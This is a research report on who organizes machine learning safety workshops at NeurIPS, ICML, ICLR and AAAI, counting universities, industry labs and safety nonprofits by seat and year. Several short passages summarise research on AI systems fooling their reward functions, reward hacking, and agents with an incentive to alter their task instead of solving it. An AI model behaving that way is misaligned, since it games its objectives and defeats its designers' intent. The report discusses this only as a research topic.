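# Who organizes machine learning safety workshops: universities, industry labs and safety nonprofits

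## What workshop organizers decide, and how to count them

A workshop at a machine learning conference is a one-day meeting on a single topic, usually held in the days after the main conference. The three best-known general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each now hosts 40 or more workshops a year. Since the mid-2010s, some of these workshops have covered AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from failures of present AI systems and from possible failures of much more capable future ones.

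A workshop's organizers propose it to a conference and run it. They work at universities, in the research arms of companies and at nonprofits. Their decisions affect which researchers meet, whose papers get an audience and which problems the field treats as safety problems. Nobody appears to have published a study of these organizing committees, so most of the evidence has to come from the workshops' own lists of organizers.

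### From proposal to workshop

Organizers start about half a year ahead. Teams that wanted a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2026 had to apply by June 6, and the workshop chairs, the researchers who run the selection, planned to answer on July 11. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) allows three pages for the proposal and two for information about the organizers.

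In those five pages, a team must name any invited speakers (people the organizers ask to give a talk, as opposed to authors whose submitted papers they select), say which of them have agreed, and list the program committee that will review submitted papers. Neu and Paquette report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they dropped proposals in the first round unless nearly all the speakers were confirmed. A team therefore needs speakers who will commit before the workshop is accepted, which probably favours well-connected organizers.

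Chairs choose workshops differently at each conference. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS invited 1,021 reviewers, recruited 353 and assigned at least two to each proposal. The chairs then decided by consensus, not by scores alone. ICLR 2026 obtained at least three reviews per proposal from 74 reviewers. ICML used no outside reviewers. Its two chairs, Neu and Paquette, split 247 proposals between them for a first reading and kept about 70. They then grouped these by topic, reread them all and chose 44 over several video calls. They acknowledge that some of these decisions reflected their personal taste as scientists.

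Once the chairs accept a workshop, the organizers write the call for papers, recruit the remaining reviewers, select the papers and moderate the day. The choice of speakers and the wording of the call probably matter most for who takes part. Invitations are the most direct method, since the organizers pick speakers by name, but they invite few people, and the NeurIPS chairs regard a dozen speakers as too many. Papers bring in far more people. Sui, Alquier and colleagues report in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that the organizers of that year's 40 workshops expected 3,685 submissions in total, or about 92 each. Who submits depends on what the call describes as in scope and where the organizers advertise it. Selecting the papers also matters, but organizers share that work with their reviewers, and under the NeurIPS guidance no reviewer should have to read more than three papers.

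Money also has some influence on who gets invited. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, offer each workshop five free registrations but no travel funding for organizers or speakers, and note that some past workshops raised outside money to bring in speakers. ICML has a similar policy. An organizer whose employer or funder can pay for flights can invite people whom another team cannot afford.

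### What the conferences require of a team

In 2025 the conferences mostly gave advice about team size. ICML recommended fewer than about eight organizers but set no hard limit. Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, saw no clear reason for a workshop to have more than five or six. Dieng, Oala and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, discouraged organizers from joining several proposals but left the matter to the chairs.

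For 2026, all three conferences introduced a limit of eight organizers per proposal. NeurIPS and ICLR also barred anyone from organizing more than two proposals. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, applied the two-proposal limit to speakers as well. ICML did not limit the number of proposals per person, but asked organizers to disclose any others they had joined. NeurIPS found five cases in which organizers broke its new limits. In its call for 2027 workshops (deadline October 9, 2026), ICLR tightened the eight-organizer limit by counting advisers and student volunteers towards it.

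All three conferences expect organizing teams to be diverse, and the NeurIPS and ICLR guidance for both years includes diversity of affiliation. The NeurIPS selection criteria for 2025 mentioned diversity and inclusion in general terms, while those for 2026 add "organizations, organization types" as examples. The 2026 guidance also criticizes teams from a single institution and recommends teams that connect academia and industry. None of the conferences sets a quota, and none mentions nonprofits. Even so, recruiting across sectors may now help a team get its proposal accepted, so a mixed committee in 2026 is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation than one from a decade earlier would be.

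The conferences also discourage the same people from returning too often. NeurIPS and ICLR expect the organizers of a workshop series to include people who have not organized it before. ICML says that the first or second workshop on a theme has a better chance of acceptance than a long-running series. When an earlier team applied again, Neu and Paquette considered whether to give the topic to a new group, and decided case by case. In 2025 and 2026, the ICLR chairs tried to avoid organizers and speakers who appeared in many workshops. Any fall in repeat organizers after 2024 could therefore come from how the conferences select workshops as much as from changes in the research community.

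Conflict-of-interest rules apply both to the chairs and to the organizers. At NeurIPS and ICLR:

- Workshop chairs may not organize a workshop or give an invited talk at one.
- Chairs and reviewers may not influence decisions on proposals from their own organization. For large corporations this covers all staff worldwide, so Andre Araujo of Google DeepMind, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, had to stand aside from any proposal with a Google colleague on it.
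- Organizers may not give talks at their own workshop, beyond a brief introduction or moderating a panel.
- Organizers should not assess a paper from someone at their own organization.

NeurIPS went further for 2026. Organizers may no longer submit papers to their own workshop, and neither may people with a personal conflict of interest, such as an organizer's doctoral students and postdocs. NeurIPS also prohibits adding organizers after the proposal deadline.

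Because of the ban on talks, a researcher who organizes a workshop one year and speaks at it the next appears on two different lists. Comparing only the organizers will therefore understate how often the same people come back.

Competition for workshop places has grown quickly. NeurIPS received 204 proposals in 2024 (Salim, Han and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*) and 477 in 2026. ICML received about 150 in 2025 and 247 in 2026.

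| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Share accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% | Sui and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | Salim and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% | Sui and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 | 40 | 26% | ICLR |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | Neu and Paquette |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% | NeurIPS |

These acceptance rates count all proposals received, except that ICML's exclude a handful of withdrawn and immediately rejected ones. Excluding invalid proposals raises the 2026 rates to 30% for ICLR and 22% for NeurIPS. Some of the variation comes from the number of rooms available. ICLR doubled its accepted workshops in 2025 because it had two days of space. Most proposals fail, and conference programmes name only the teams that succeeded, so a list of organizers reflects any preference the chairs have for certain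 kinds of team as well as the interests of the researchers who applied.

### Sectors and counting rules

Organizers fall into four sectors:

- **University**: faculty, postdocs and students at a university.
- **Industry lab**: staff in the research arm of a company, such as DeepMind, Google Brain or IBM Research.
- **Safety nonprofit**: staff of an organization, neither a university nor a company, whose stated purpose is reducing risks from AI. Examples are the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.
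- **Other research institute or government**: staff of public research institutes, national laboratories, government agencies and nonprofit institutes with a different purpose.

The unit of counting is a seat, which is one person on one committee, so someone who organizes three workshops fills three seats. Seats are the right measure of how much of the organizing a sector does, but they overstate the number of people involved, so a tally over several years needs both figures. Because the conferences now cap team size, it is also better to compare a sector's share of seats across years than its raw total.

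Each organizer belongs to the sector of their employer on the day of the workshop. The date matters because people may change jobs in the six months between a NeurIPS proposal and the event. Conference programmes often omit employers, as the official NeurIPS list for 2022 does. The workshop's own website is then the first place to look, followed by papers or personal pages from the same months. Names also need checking for duplicates. The 2022 list names Aviral Kumar twice for a workshop on offline reinforcement learning (training a system from fixed, previously recorded data), so the seven names refer to six people.

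Some organizers hold two posts at once, as do some workshop chairs. ICML listed Natalie Schluter, one of its 2025 workshop chairs, under both Apple's machine learning research group and the Technical University of Denmark. Assigning such a person to one sector would be a guess, and counting them as half in each would produce totals that readers couldn't match to names. Dual posts therefore have a separate row.

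Within the university sector, we count students separately from faculty wherever the sources give a rank, because a professor and a first-year doctoral student each fill one organizer seat but differ a great deal in whom they can persuade to speak. If no source gives the rank, we list the seat as "university, rank unknown". A doctoral student on a summer internship at a company still counts as a student.

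Advisers and volunteers are harder to count consistently, because ICML doesn't count volunteers toward its limit of eight organizers, while ICLR will count them from 2027. This report counts only people whom the workshop lists as organizers. If a website lists advisers under a separate heading, the report names them in a note.

### Three hard cases

Committees are small, so one doubtful classification can change the result. Reclassifying one person changes a sector's share by 20 percentage points on a team of five and by 12.5 on a team of eight.

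**OpenAI** began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it created a company, OpenAI LP, which could offer investors a capped return, and most of its staff went to work there. Its researchers count as industry lab staff from that date. Before then, they count under other research institutes, because OpenAI was not a company and its stated purpose was to build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, not specifically to reduce the risks, so it does not fit the definition of a safety nonprofit. Some readers will reasonably object that OpenAI already resembled an industry lab in its research and hiring. Any table that covers those years should therefore show OpenAI seats by name so that readers can reclassify them. The exact day of the change does not affect the count, because none of the three conferences took place between December 2018 and May 2019.

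**Victoria Krakovna** is a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under the employer rule, she counts once, in the industry lab sector, for any workshop held while she worked at DeepMind. Co-founding an organization is not the same as working there, so she does not hold a dual post. However, the rule leaves out that a founder may bring a nonprofit's contacts and concerns to a committee on which the nonprofit has no employee. The remedy is to record founding and board roles in a separate column and to give a second figure for the number of committees with any tie to a safety nonprofit, through either employment or one of these roles. If the two figures differ widely, employment alone is a poor guide to the nonprofits' presence.

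**The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)** is part of the University of Cambridge and studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, including AI. Its purpose overlaps with a safety nonprofit's, but the university employs its researchers, and the definition of a safety nonprofit excludes universities. CSER staff therefore count as university researchers, marked as working at a center devoted to existential risk. The mark helps in judging whether workshops connect different communities. Without it, a committee of a CSER researcher and a nonprofit employee would look like cooperation between two sectors, although the two might have known each other for years and share funders.

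### Which workshops belong in the count

A workshop qualifies if safety, alignment or reliability appears as a subject in its title or call for papers. Alignment here means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and reliability means that a system keeps working properly when conditions change. Who organized the workshop doesn't affect whether it qualifies, because a sample built by collecting the workshops that well-known safety researchers ran would inevitably repeat the same names. That would exaggerate committee overlap (the share of people whom two committees have in common) and probably also homophily (the share of collaborations that stay inside one group).

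The easiest way to start counting safety workshops is to search their titles. A search for words that start with "safe", "align" or "reliab" finds 3 of the 56 workshops at NeurIPS 2024, 3 of the 40 at ICLR 2025 and 8 of the 102 at NeurIPS 2026. Anyone can repeat that search, but each match has to be checked. One of the ICLR matches is the "Second Workshop on Representational Alignment", a phrase that usually refers to how similarly two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, represent the same information. One of the NeurIPS 2026 matches is a workshop on child safety, which may concern the protection of young users more than the behaviour of AI systems in general. A workshop like these is excluded, and the reason recorded, if its call for papers does not treat the safety, alignment or reliability of AI systems as a main subject.

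A search of titles also misses relevant workshops. ICML 2026 accepted "Mechanistic Interpretability", on how neural networks compute their answers, and "Technical AI Governance Research". NeurIPS 2024 had "Red Teaming GenAI", on attacking AI systems to find their faults. None of these titles contains any of the three words, so each workshop qualifies only if its call for papers qualifies.

The problem has probably grown worse in recent years, because ICML steers organizers away from obvious titles. In its calls for 2025 and 2026, it uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too common to make a proposal stand out, and suggests "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" as a more distinctive choice. A team that follows this advice may run a safety workshop without saying so in the title. Some of these workshops can be found by reading their own calls, but a count for 2025 and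 2026 is still likely to be too low.

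## 2015 to 2018: university researchers start the first workshops

In April 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, sent out a call for papers for a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. It took place that June at ICML in New York. The workshop ran again, with some different organizers, in December 2016 at NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) in Barcelona and in August 2017 at ICML in Sydney. In December 2017 some of the same people ran a related workshop, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, at NIPS.

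Eleven people filled the 20 organizer seats at these four workshops. University researchers held 18 of the seats, and staff of one safety nonprofit held the other two. No organizer came from an industry lab, although researchers from Google and DeepMind gave talks.

### The four committees

| Workshop | Organizers | University seats | Of which students | Safety nonprofit seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
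| ICML 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford, student), Percy Liang (Stanford, faculty), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State, faculty), Adrian Weller (Cambridge, researcher), Andrew Critch (MIRI), Jessica Taylor (MIRI) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| NIPS 2016 | Steinhardt (Stanford, student), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley, student), Weller (Cambridge, researcher), David Duvenaud (Toronto, faculty), Liang (Stanford, faculty) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
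| ICML 2017 | Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley, student), Steinhardt (Stanford, student), Weller (Cambridge, researcher), Smitha Milli (Berkeley, student) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| NIPS 2017 | Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley, student), Steinhardt (Stanford, student), Duvenaud (Toronto, faculty), David Krueger (Montreal, student), Anca Dragan (Berkeley, faculty) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The calls for papers for the two 2016 workshops give the organizers' names and employers. Steinhardt listed six organizers in the ICML call (*CfP*, 2016) and five in the NIPS call (*CfP*, 2016). The 2017 records are less detailed. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) confirms the team of four but omits their employers. Weller sent the 2017 call (*CfP*, 2017) from a Cambridge address and copied in Hadfield-Menell and Milli at Berkeley addresses. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues,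 gives only their names.

These lists don't include ranks, so the career stages in the table come from general knowledge of the organizers' careers, as do the employers of Dragan and Krueger. Anyone repeating the count should check both against CVs. On this basis, students held nine of the 18 university seats, faculty held six and Weller held three. Nine people held these seats: four students, four faculty members and Weller.

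The ICML 2017 committee had no faculty. Students could evidently get a workshop accepted at a major conference in those years, though their teams often included senior colleagues. Liang, who was on both 2016 committees, was Steinhardt's doctoral adviser.

The two committee members from a nonprofit, Critch and Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. They made up a third of the first committee, so the series did not begin entirely inside universities.

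MIRI was also turning towards machine learning. MIRI (2016) announced in its May newsletter that half its team would join a new research program focused on machine learning. From May 27 to June 17 it held a free program of talks and workshops at its offices, which ended the day before ICML, according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* lists Dietterich, Taylor and Critch, half of the ICML workshop's six organizers, among the speakers. They cannot have met through the program, because Steinhardt had already named all six organizers in April, but their participation shows that their contact went beyond being listed together as organizers.

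Nobody from MIRI joined the next three committees, and none of the calls gives a reason.

### Industry researchers as speakers

Speakers are on record only for the two NIPS workshops. The ICML 2016 call names none, and neither does the ICML 2017 program.

The NIPS (2016) schedule has seven half-hour talks and five 15-minute talks. The conference website labels at least four of the half-hour talks as invited: *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* by Zinkevich (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* by Goodfellow, *Learning Reliable Objectives* by Dragan (2016) and an untitled talk by Tygar (2016). It labels a 15-minute talk, *Summoning Demons* by Suciu (2016), as contributed. Slot length is therefore a reasonable guide to who was invited, and the table uses it for both years.

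| Workshop | University | Industry lab | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | Yishay Mansour (Tel Aviv), Jennifer Hill (New York University), Doug Tygar (Berkeley), Anca Dragan (Berkeley), Mykel Kochenderfer (Stanford) | Martin Zinkevich (Google) | Ian Goodfellow |
| NIPS 2017 | Satinder Singh (Michigan), Gillian Hadfield (Southern California), Owain Evans (Oxford) | Ian Goodfellow (Google Brain), Jan Leike (DeepMind) | Paul Christiano |

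The programs do not list employers, so these entries also rest on general knowledge of where each person worked that month. Mansour's entry is the least certain because he has combined his professorship with industry posts. OpenAI, still a nonprofit at the time, has its own column.

Industry labs supplied one of seven invited speakers in 2016 and two of six in 2017, or two of seven and three of six if OpenAI counts as an industry lab. Industry's share rose either way, but with so few speakers the rise is weak evidence of a trend. The difference between speakers and organizers is clearer, since industry researchers gave three of the 13 invited talks but held none of the 20 organizer seats.

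Google's researchers also took part without an invitation. In 2016, Google's D. Sculley gave two of the five short talks, one on a checklist for testing machine learning systems before companies rely on them and the other on a tool for finding errors in such systems. Engineers who maintained large systems evidently saw the call for papers as relevant to their work.

The invited speakers in 2016 came from largely unrelated research areas. Kochenderfer described an aircraft collision avoidance system. Hill drew lessons from a competition between methods of causal inference (working out cause and effect from data), and Mansour presented a way to make predictions when an adversary has corrupted some of the observations.

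In 2017 more of the speakers worked on long-term safety, meaning risks from AI systems much more capable than present ones. Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, Leike on learning reward functions (which produce the scores a system is trained to maximize), and Evans on using machine learning to predict people's considered judgments. Evans counts as a university researcher, but he should be marked the same way as CSER's staff because he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center concerned with existential risk.

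No employee of a safety nonprofit gave an invited talk in either year, but nonprofits funded some of the speakers. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists Evans and Christiano among the researchers the institute funded.

### From "reliable" to "aligned"

The organizers changed the title in December 2017, but the contents of their calls had been changing for more than a year.

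| Workshop | Main topics | Research fields named |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | None |
| NIPS 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Human-robot interaction, security, causal inference, multi-agent systems |
| ICML 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation | Reinforcement learning, human-robot interaction, game theory, cognitive science, security |
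| NIPS 2017 | Learning complex rewards, engineering reliable systems, limits on what systems and users know and can work out | None |

The organizers asked in the ICML 2016 call how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would continue to do so. They gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples, and wanted methods that were principled or came with guarantees of performance. A researcher with no interest in advanced AI could have responded without noticing that the call was related to it. The main hint was a phrase about keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run".

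The organizers went further in the NIPS 2016 call for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, asking how to build autonomous systems safely at a scale where people can no longer easily monitor them and adding value learning, the problem of getting a system to infer what people want. The conference program lists the other four topics but not value learning, so someone who read only the program would have seen a workshop on reliability engineering.

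The title of ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop in Sydney again mentioned only reliability, but the longer call that the organizers emailed invited papers on "value alignment" and on reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. The organizers were therefore asking for alignment papers before "aligned" appeared in a workshop title.

Safety researchers were already using the word "alignment". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research areas for MIRI, all concerned with keeping a system's behaviour in line with its operators' interests. Taylor and Critch, two of its authors, helped run the ICML workshop that year. The 2017 organizers may not have taken the word from MIRI, since AI ethicists were also using it, but readers who knew MIRI's work would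 have recognized it.

In 2016 the organizers named four fields they wanted to bring together, and their speakers closely matched the list: Dragan works on human-robot interaction, Tygar on security and Hill on causal inference. In December 2017 they named no fields and instead described problems, several in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. In the 2016 calls, the organizers also welcomed papers outside the listed topics without further conditions, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues required such papers to deal with value alignment.

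A statistician's research on how medical software performs at a new hospital would have fitted easily under "adaptation" in 2016. The 2017 title didn't make it clear that such work still qualified, but it did, because reliability remained one of the three main topics. Anqi Liu, for example, gave a short talk in 2017 on how systems cope when their inputs change, a subject that had also been on the 2016 program.

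The new framing probably appealed more to some other people. The organizers opened the 2017 description by comparing misaligned machines with people whose incentives are misaligned, a standard subject in economics. Hadfield, who works on law and economics, took up the comparison in her talk. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) summarizes her argument that designers specifying a machine's goals, like people writing a contract, cannot foresee every situation, and that the resulting gaps can cause problems.

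The same article describes the 2017 workshop as more focused on the long term than its predecessors. Goodfellow's two talks fit that description. In 2016 he spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A year later he argued that they also matter for advanced systems, because a system trying to maximize a reward might come across inputs that fool the reward function itself. This argument gave security researchers a reason to attend an alignment workshop.

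### Safety organizations as sponsors

After the first workshop, safety organizations supported the series with money and publicity instead of joining the organizers. Steinhardt thanked three sponsors of the NIPS 2016 workshop. They were the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had made AI risk a priority that year, and two University of Cambridge research centers, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Weller, one of the workshop's organizers, was also at Cambridge.

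CSER wrote that it co-sponsored the workshop because such events "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It said this one had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety, and it described all 29 papers as AI safety research. The organizers, writing for machine learning researchers, had talked about strengthening "the field of reliability engineering". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs can serve both purposes. But some authors may have thought of their papers only as reliability work, so CSER's figure doesn't show how many people saw themselves as safety researchers.

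The Future of Life Institute claimed a larger part in the ICML 2016 workshop, which it said it had "co-organized and sponsored". Steinhardt's call lists nobody from the institute, so this report does not count it as having a seat on the committee. Co-organizing might have meant help with planning or publicity. Counting the institute would still leave one committee in four with a known tie to a safety nonprofit, because MIRI staff were already on this one.

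The institute said the same of another NIPS 2016 workshop, Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, which it called an AI safety workshop. Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands organized it. Their description in the conference program is about understanding what complex models have learned, with crime forecasting as the main example. It does not mention safety, alignment or reliability, so the count excludes this workshop. Counting every event that a safety organization supported would overstate the size of the field by including workshops that their organizers did not intend as safety events.

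A funder that wanted machine learning researchers to take up safety could reach them cheaply by putting a few thousand dollars towards a NIPS workshop. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6,771 to Stanford for one on machine learning and computer security, under its program on risks from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute spent 6% of its $2.6 million budget for 2016, or about $156,000, on conferences, and most of that went on preparing its own meeting at Asilomar in California. Its research grants totaled $7.1 million for 37 teams and paid for 15 workshops as well as research. The calls show no sign that sponsors chose the speakers or the papers.

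### The ethics workshops at AAAI

AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, holds an annual conference on all areas of AI. It hosted workshops on ethics in 2015, 2016 and 2017, so this series began before the one at ICML and NIPS. AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, held in San Francisco in February 2017, had six organizers:

- Paula Boddington and Miles Brundage, Oxford
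- Joanna Bryson, Bath
- Judy Goldsmith, Kentucky
- Ben Kuipers, Michigan
- Toby Walsh (chair), University of New South Wales, Data61 and TU Berlin

Five of the six count as university researchers. Walsh goes in the row for dual posts because Data61 is part of Australia's national research agency. Industry labs had no seats, as at ICML and NIPS, and neither did safety nonprofits. None of the six organized any of the four workshops described above.

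The AAAI organizers chose a broader range of topics, including unemployment, military and commercial uses of autonomous systems, and the safeguards that AI research needs. Value alignment was one of eight topics, so the workshop is not counted as a safety workshop, but the topic received a good deal of attention. Walsh chaired a panel on value alignment with Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and Matthias Scheutz, ten months before "aligned" appeared in a NIPS workshop title. The only invited speaker, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, talked about using AI for social good.

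Organizers also played a larger part in the program than they did at NIPS. Goldsmith and Walsh both presented work at their own workshop, a practice that NeurIPS and ICLR now forbid. Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell are the only organizers listed as speakers at the 2016 and 2017 NIPS workshops, and they gave only the opening remarks.

The two series had separate organizing teams, but they drew on some of the same researchers and the same funder. Dragan gave an invited talk at NIPS in December 2016, and two months later the AAAI program included her work with Russell and Pieter Abbeel on a machine's off switch. The Future of Life Institute reported playing an important role in the 2016 AAAI workshop, and two of the 2017 panelists, Conitzer and Russell, had grants from the institute.

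The ethics series soon grew from a workshop into a conference, which AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held over two days in New Orleans in February 2018. PhilEvents' *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* lists the conference's concerns as value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation and the loss of jobs.

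## 2019 to 2021: industry lab staff join the committees

In May 2019, about 100 people attended the Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR in New Orleans. Four of its eight organizers worked at DeepMind, whereas industry lab staff had held none of the 20 organizer seats at the 2016 and 2017 workshops. According to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), ICLR had not hosted workshops on separate topics before, so the team had no predecessor there.

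### Who ran and reviewed the ICLR 2019 workshop

The call for papers, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* (2019), gives the organizers' employers:

- DeepMind: Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang, Victoria Krakovna and Jonathan Uesato
- Universities: Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge), Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich) and Andrew Trask (Oxford)
- Dual post: Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI)

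Neither of Weller's posts was at a company, so half the organizers worked in industry however he is classified. No organizer worked for a safety nonprofit, but Krakovna had co-founded one, the Future of Life Institute, which published her report on the workshop.

The reviewer list from ICLR (2019) has 45 entries but 44 people, because Ian Goodfellow appears twice.

| Sector | Reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
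| University | 28 | 64% |
| Industry lab | 13 | 30% |
| Other research institute | 2 | 5% |
| Dual post | 1 | 2% |
| Safety nonprofit | 0 | 0% |

Six of the industry reviewers worked at DeepMind, three at OpenAI, two at Google Brain, and one each at IBM Research and the Bosch Center for AI. The reviewer with a dual post was Taylan Cemgil, of Boğaziçi University and DeepMind. Three of the organizers (Jiang, Heinze-Deml and Trask) also wrote emergency reviews. Including them brings the total to 47 reviewers, 30 from universities and 14 from industry, and leaves the proportions almost unchanged.

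OpenAI is the doubtful case because it set up its company between the paper deadline on February 22 and the decisions on March 22. Its three reviewers count as industry because organizations are classified by their status on the day of the workshop. Counting them under "other research institutes" would lower industry's share to 23%.

DeepMind staff made up half the organizing committee but only six of the 44 reviewers, or seven with Cemgil. The organizers evidently looked well beyond their own employers for reviewers.

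### Speakers and panels

ICLR's final schedule has three invited talks, by Cynthia Rudin, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Ian Goodfellow. Catherine Olsson, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Rohin Shah and Jiang joined them on two panels, which Chiappa and Krakovna moderated.

Four of these seven speakers and panelists were university researchers: Hadfield-Menell and Shah at Berkeley, Rudin at Duke and Lakkaraju at Harvard. The other three worked in industry. Rudin's and Lakkaraju's employers come from general knowledge and should be checked before the count is repeated. Goodfellow's and Olsson's should be checked too, because the call listed them as Google Brain staff in advance. Goodfellow moved to Apple at about that time, but he would still count as industry.

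Industry researchers gave one of the three invited talks, and DeepMind employees gave none. In 2016 and 2017, industry researchers gave three of 13, but with so few talks it is hard to tell whether the share changed. The makeup of the organizing committees clearly changed.

The organizers arranged the day around three areas, with one invited talk and one contributed talk in each:

- Specification means defining what a system is for. Hadfield-Menell described value alignment as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system works out people's goals from their behaviour.
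- Robustness means designing a system to withstand disturbances. Goodfellow argued for defences that change over time, and for studying attackers who do more than make tiny changes to an input.
- Assurance means monitoring and controlling a system in use. Rudin argued that a model people can understand need not be less accurate.

This scheme put near-term and long-term problems under the same headings, which fit the organizers' aim of bringing together the researchers who worked on each. Reward hacking and fairness, for example, both came under specification. The panelists concluded that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also saw the link between adversarial examples and alignment that Goodfellow had described in 2017, but warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

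### How submissions limited the organizers

The accepted papers were much less balanced than the program of talks. Krakovna sorted them as follows:

| Topic | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |
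| Total | 35 |

Adversarial examples were the subject of 40% of the papers, although the organizers did not name them among the 11 topics in their call for papers. They fitted most naturally under just one of those topics, worst-case robustness. Fairness and privacy each had their own topic but together accounted for three papers.

The imbalance seems to reflect what researchers submitted more than how the organizers selected papers. Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted (47%). The organizers had also recruited reviewers who could judge other subjects, such as Solon Barocas and Nina Grgic-Hlaca, who both study fairness.

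Rejecting papers on a crowded topic doesn't give organizers more papers on a neglected one. To make the five long-term papers a third of the total, they would have had to cut the other 30 to 10, shrinking the workshop from 35 papers to 15.

The organizers had more control over the talks than over the papers. Hadfield-Menell gave one of the three invited talks and David Krueger gave one of the three contributed talks, so long-term safety accounted for a third of the talks but only a seventh of the papers. Krueger's paper showed that some systems have an incentive to change their task instead of solving it. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early.

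The count of five depends on where one draws the line between near-term and long-term work. Ryan Carey's paper, on a type of agent less prone to exploiting errors in its reward, is clearly long-term. So is Vanessa Kosoy's, on agents that avoid irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to an adviser. Two others are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents trained in a few simple environments avoid catastrophes in new ones, work that could also count as safe reinforcement learning. Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments oversee a private market of AI regulators, which could also apply to present systems.

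Krakovna does not report how many long-term papers the organizers rejected, so reviewers may have judged them more strictly. The more likely explanation is that few people were working on long-term safety in 2019, while research on adversarial examples was already a large field.

The same thing happened two years later at ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* workshop, held online in May 2021. The organizers wanted to connect researchers who study attacks on models with those who study how to keep systems such as self-driving cars within safe limits. Judging by their titles, only three of the 50 papers in the program are about keeping a system within safe or moral limits, and most of the rest are about attacks and defences.

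### Security and cooperation workshops

The committees of three other workshops from these years show whether DeepMind's large share at ICLR 2019 was typical.

| Workshop | University | Industry lab | Dual post | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, ICML 2019 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperative AI, NeurIPS 2020 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
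| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR 2021 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 34 |

No safety nonprofit was represented on any of these committees. Only the two ICLR workshops qualify as safety workshops under the counting rules. The topics in ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) include data poisoning, model stealing and formal verification, but not safety, alignment or reliability as such. The Cooperative AI organizers listed ten topics, such as negotiation and team formation, and mentioned learning human preferences only in their introduction. The ICML and Cooperative AI workshops are included here for comparison and are not counted in the safety workshop totals.

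Industry staff held nine of the 34 seats. Six worked at DeepMind, and the other three were at Google Brain, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the growth in industry's share therefore came from DeepMind, or its researchers individually, choosing to take part.

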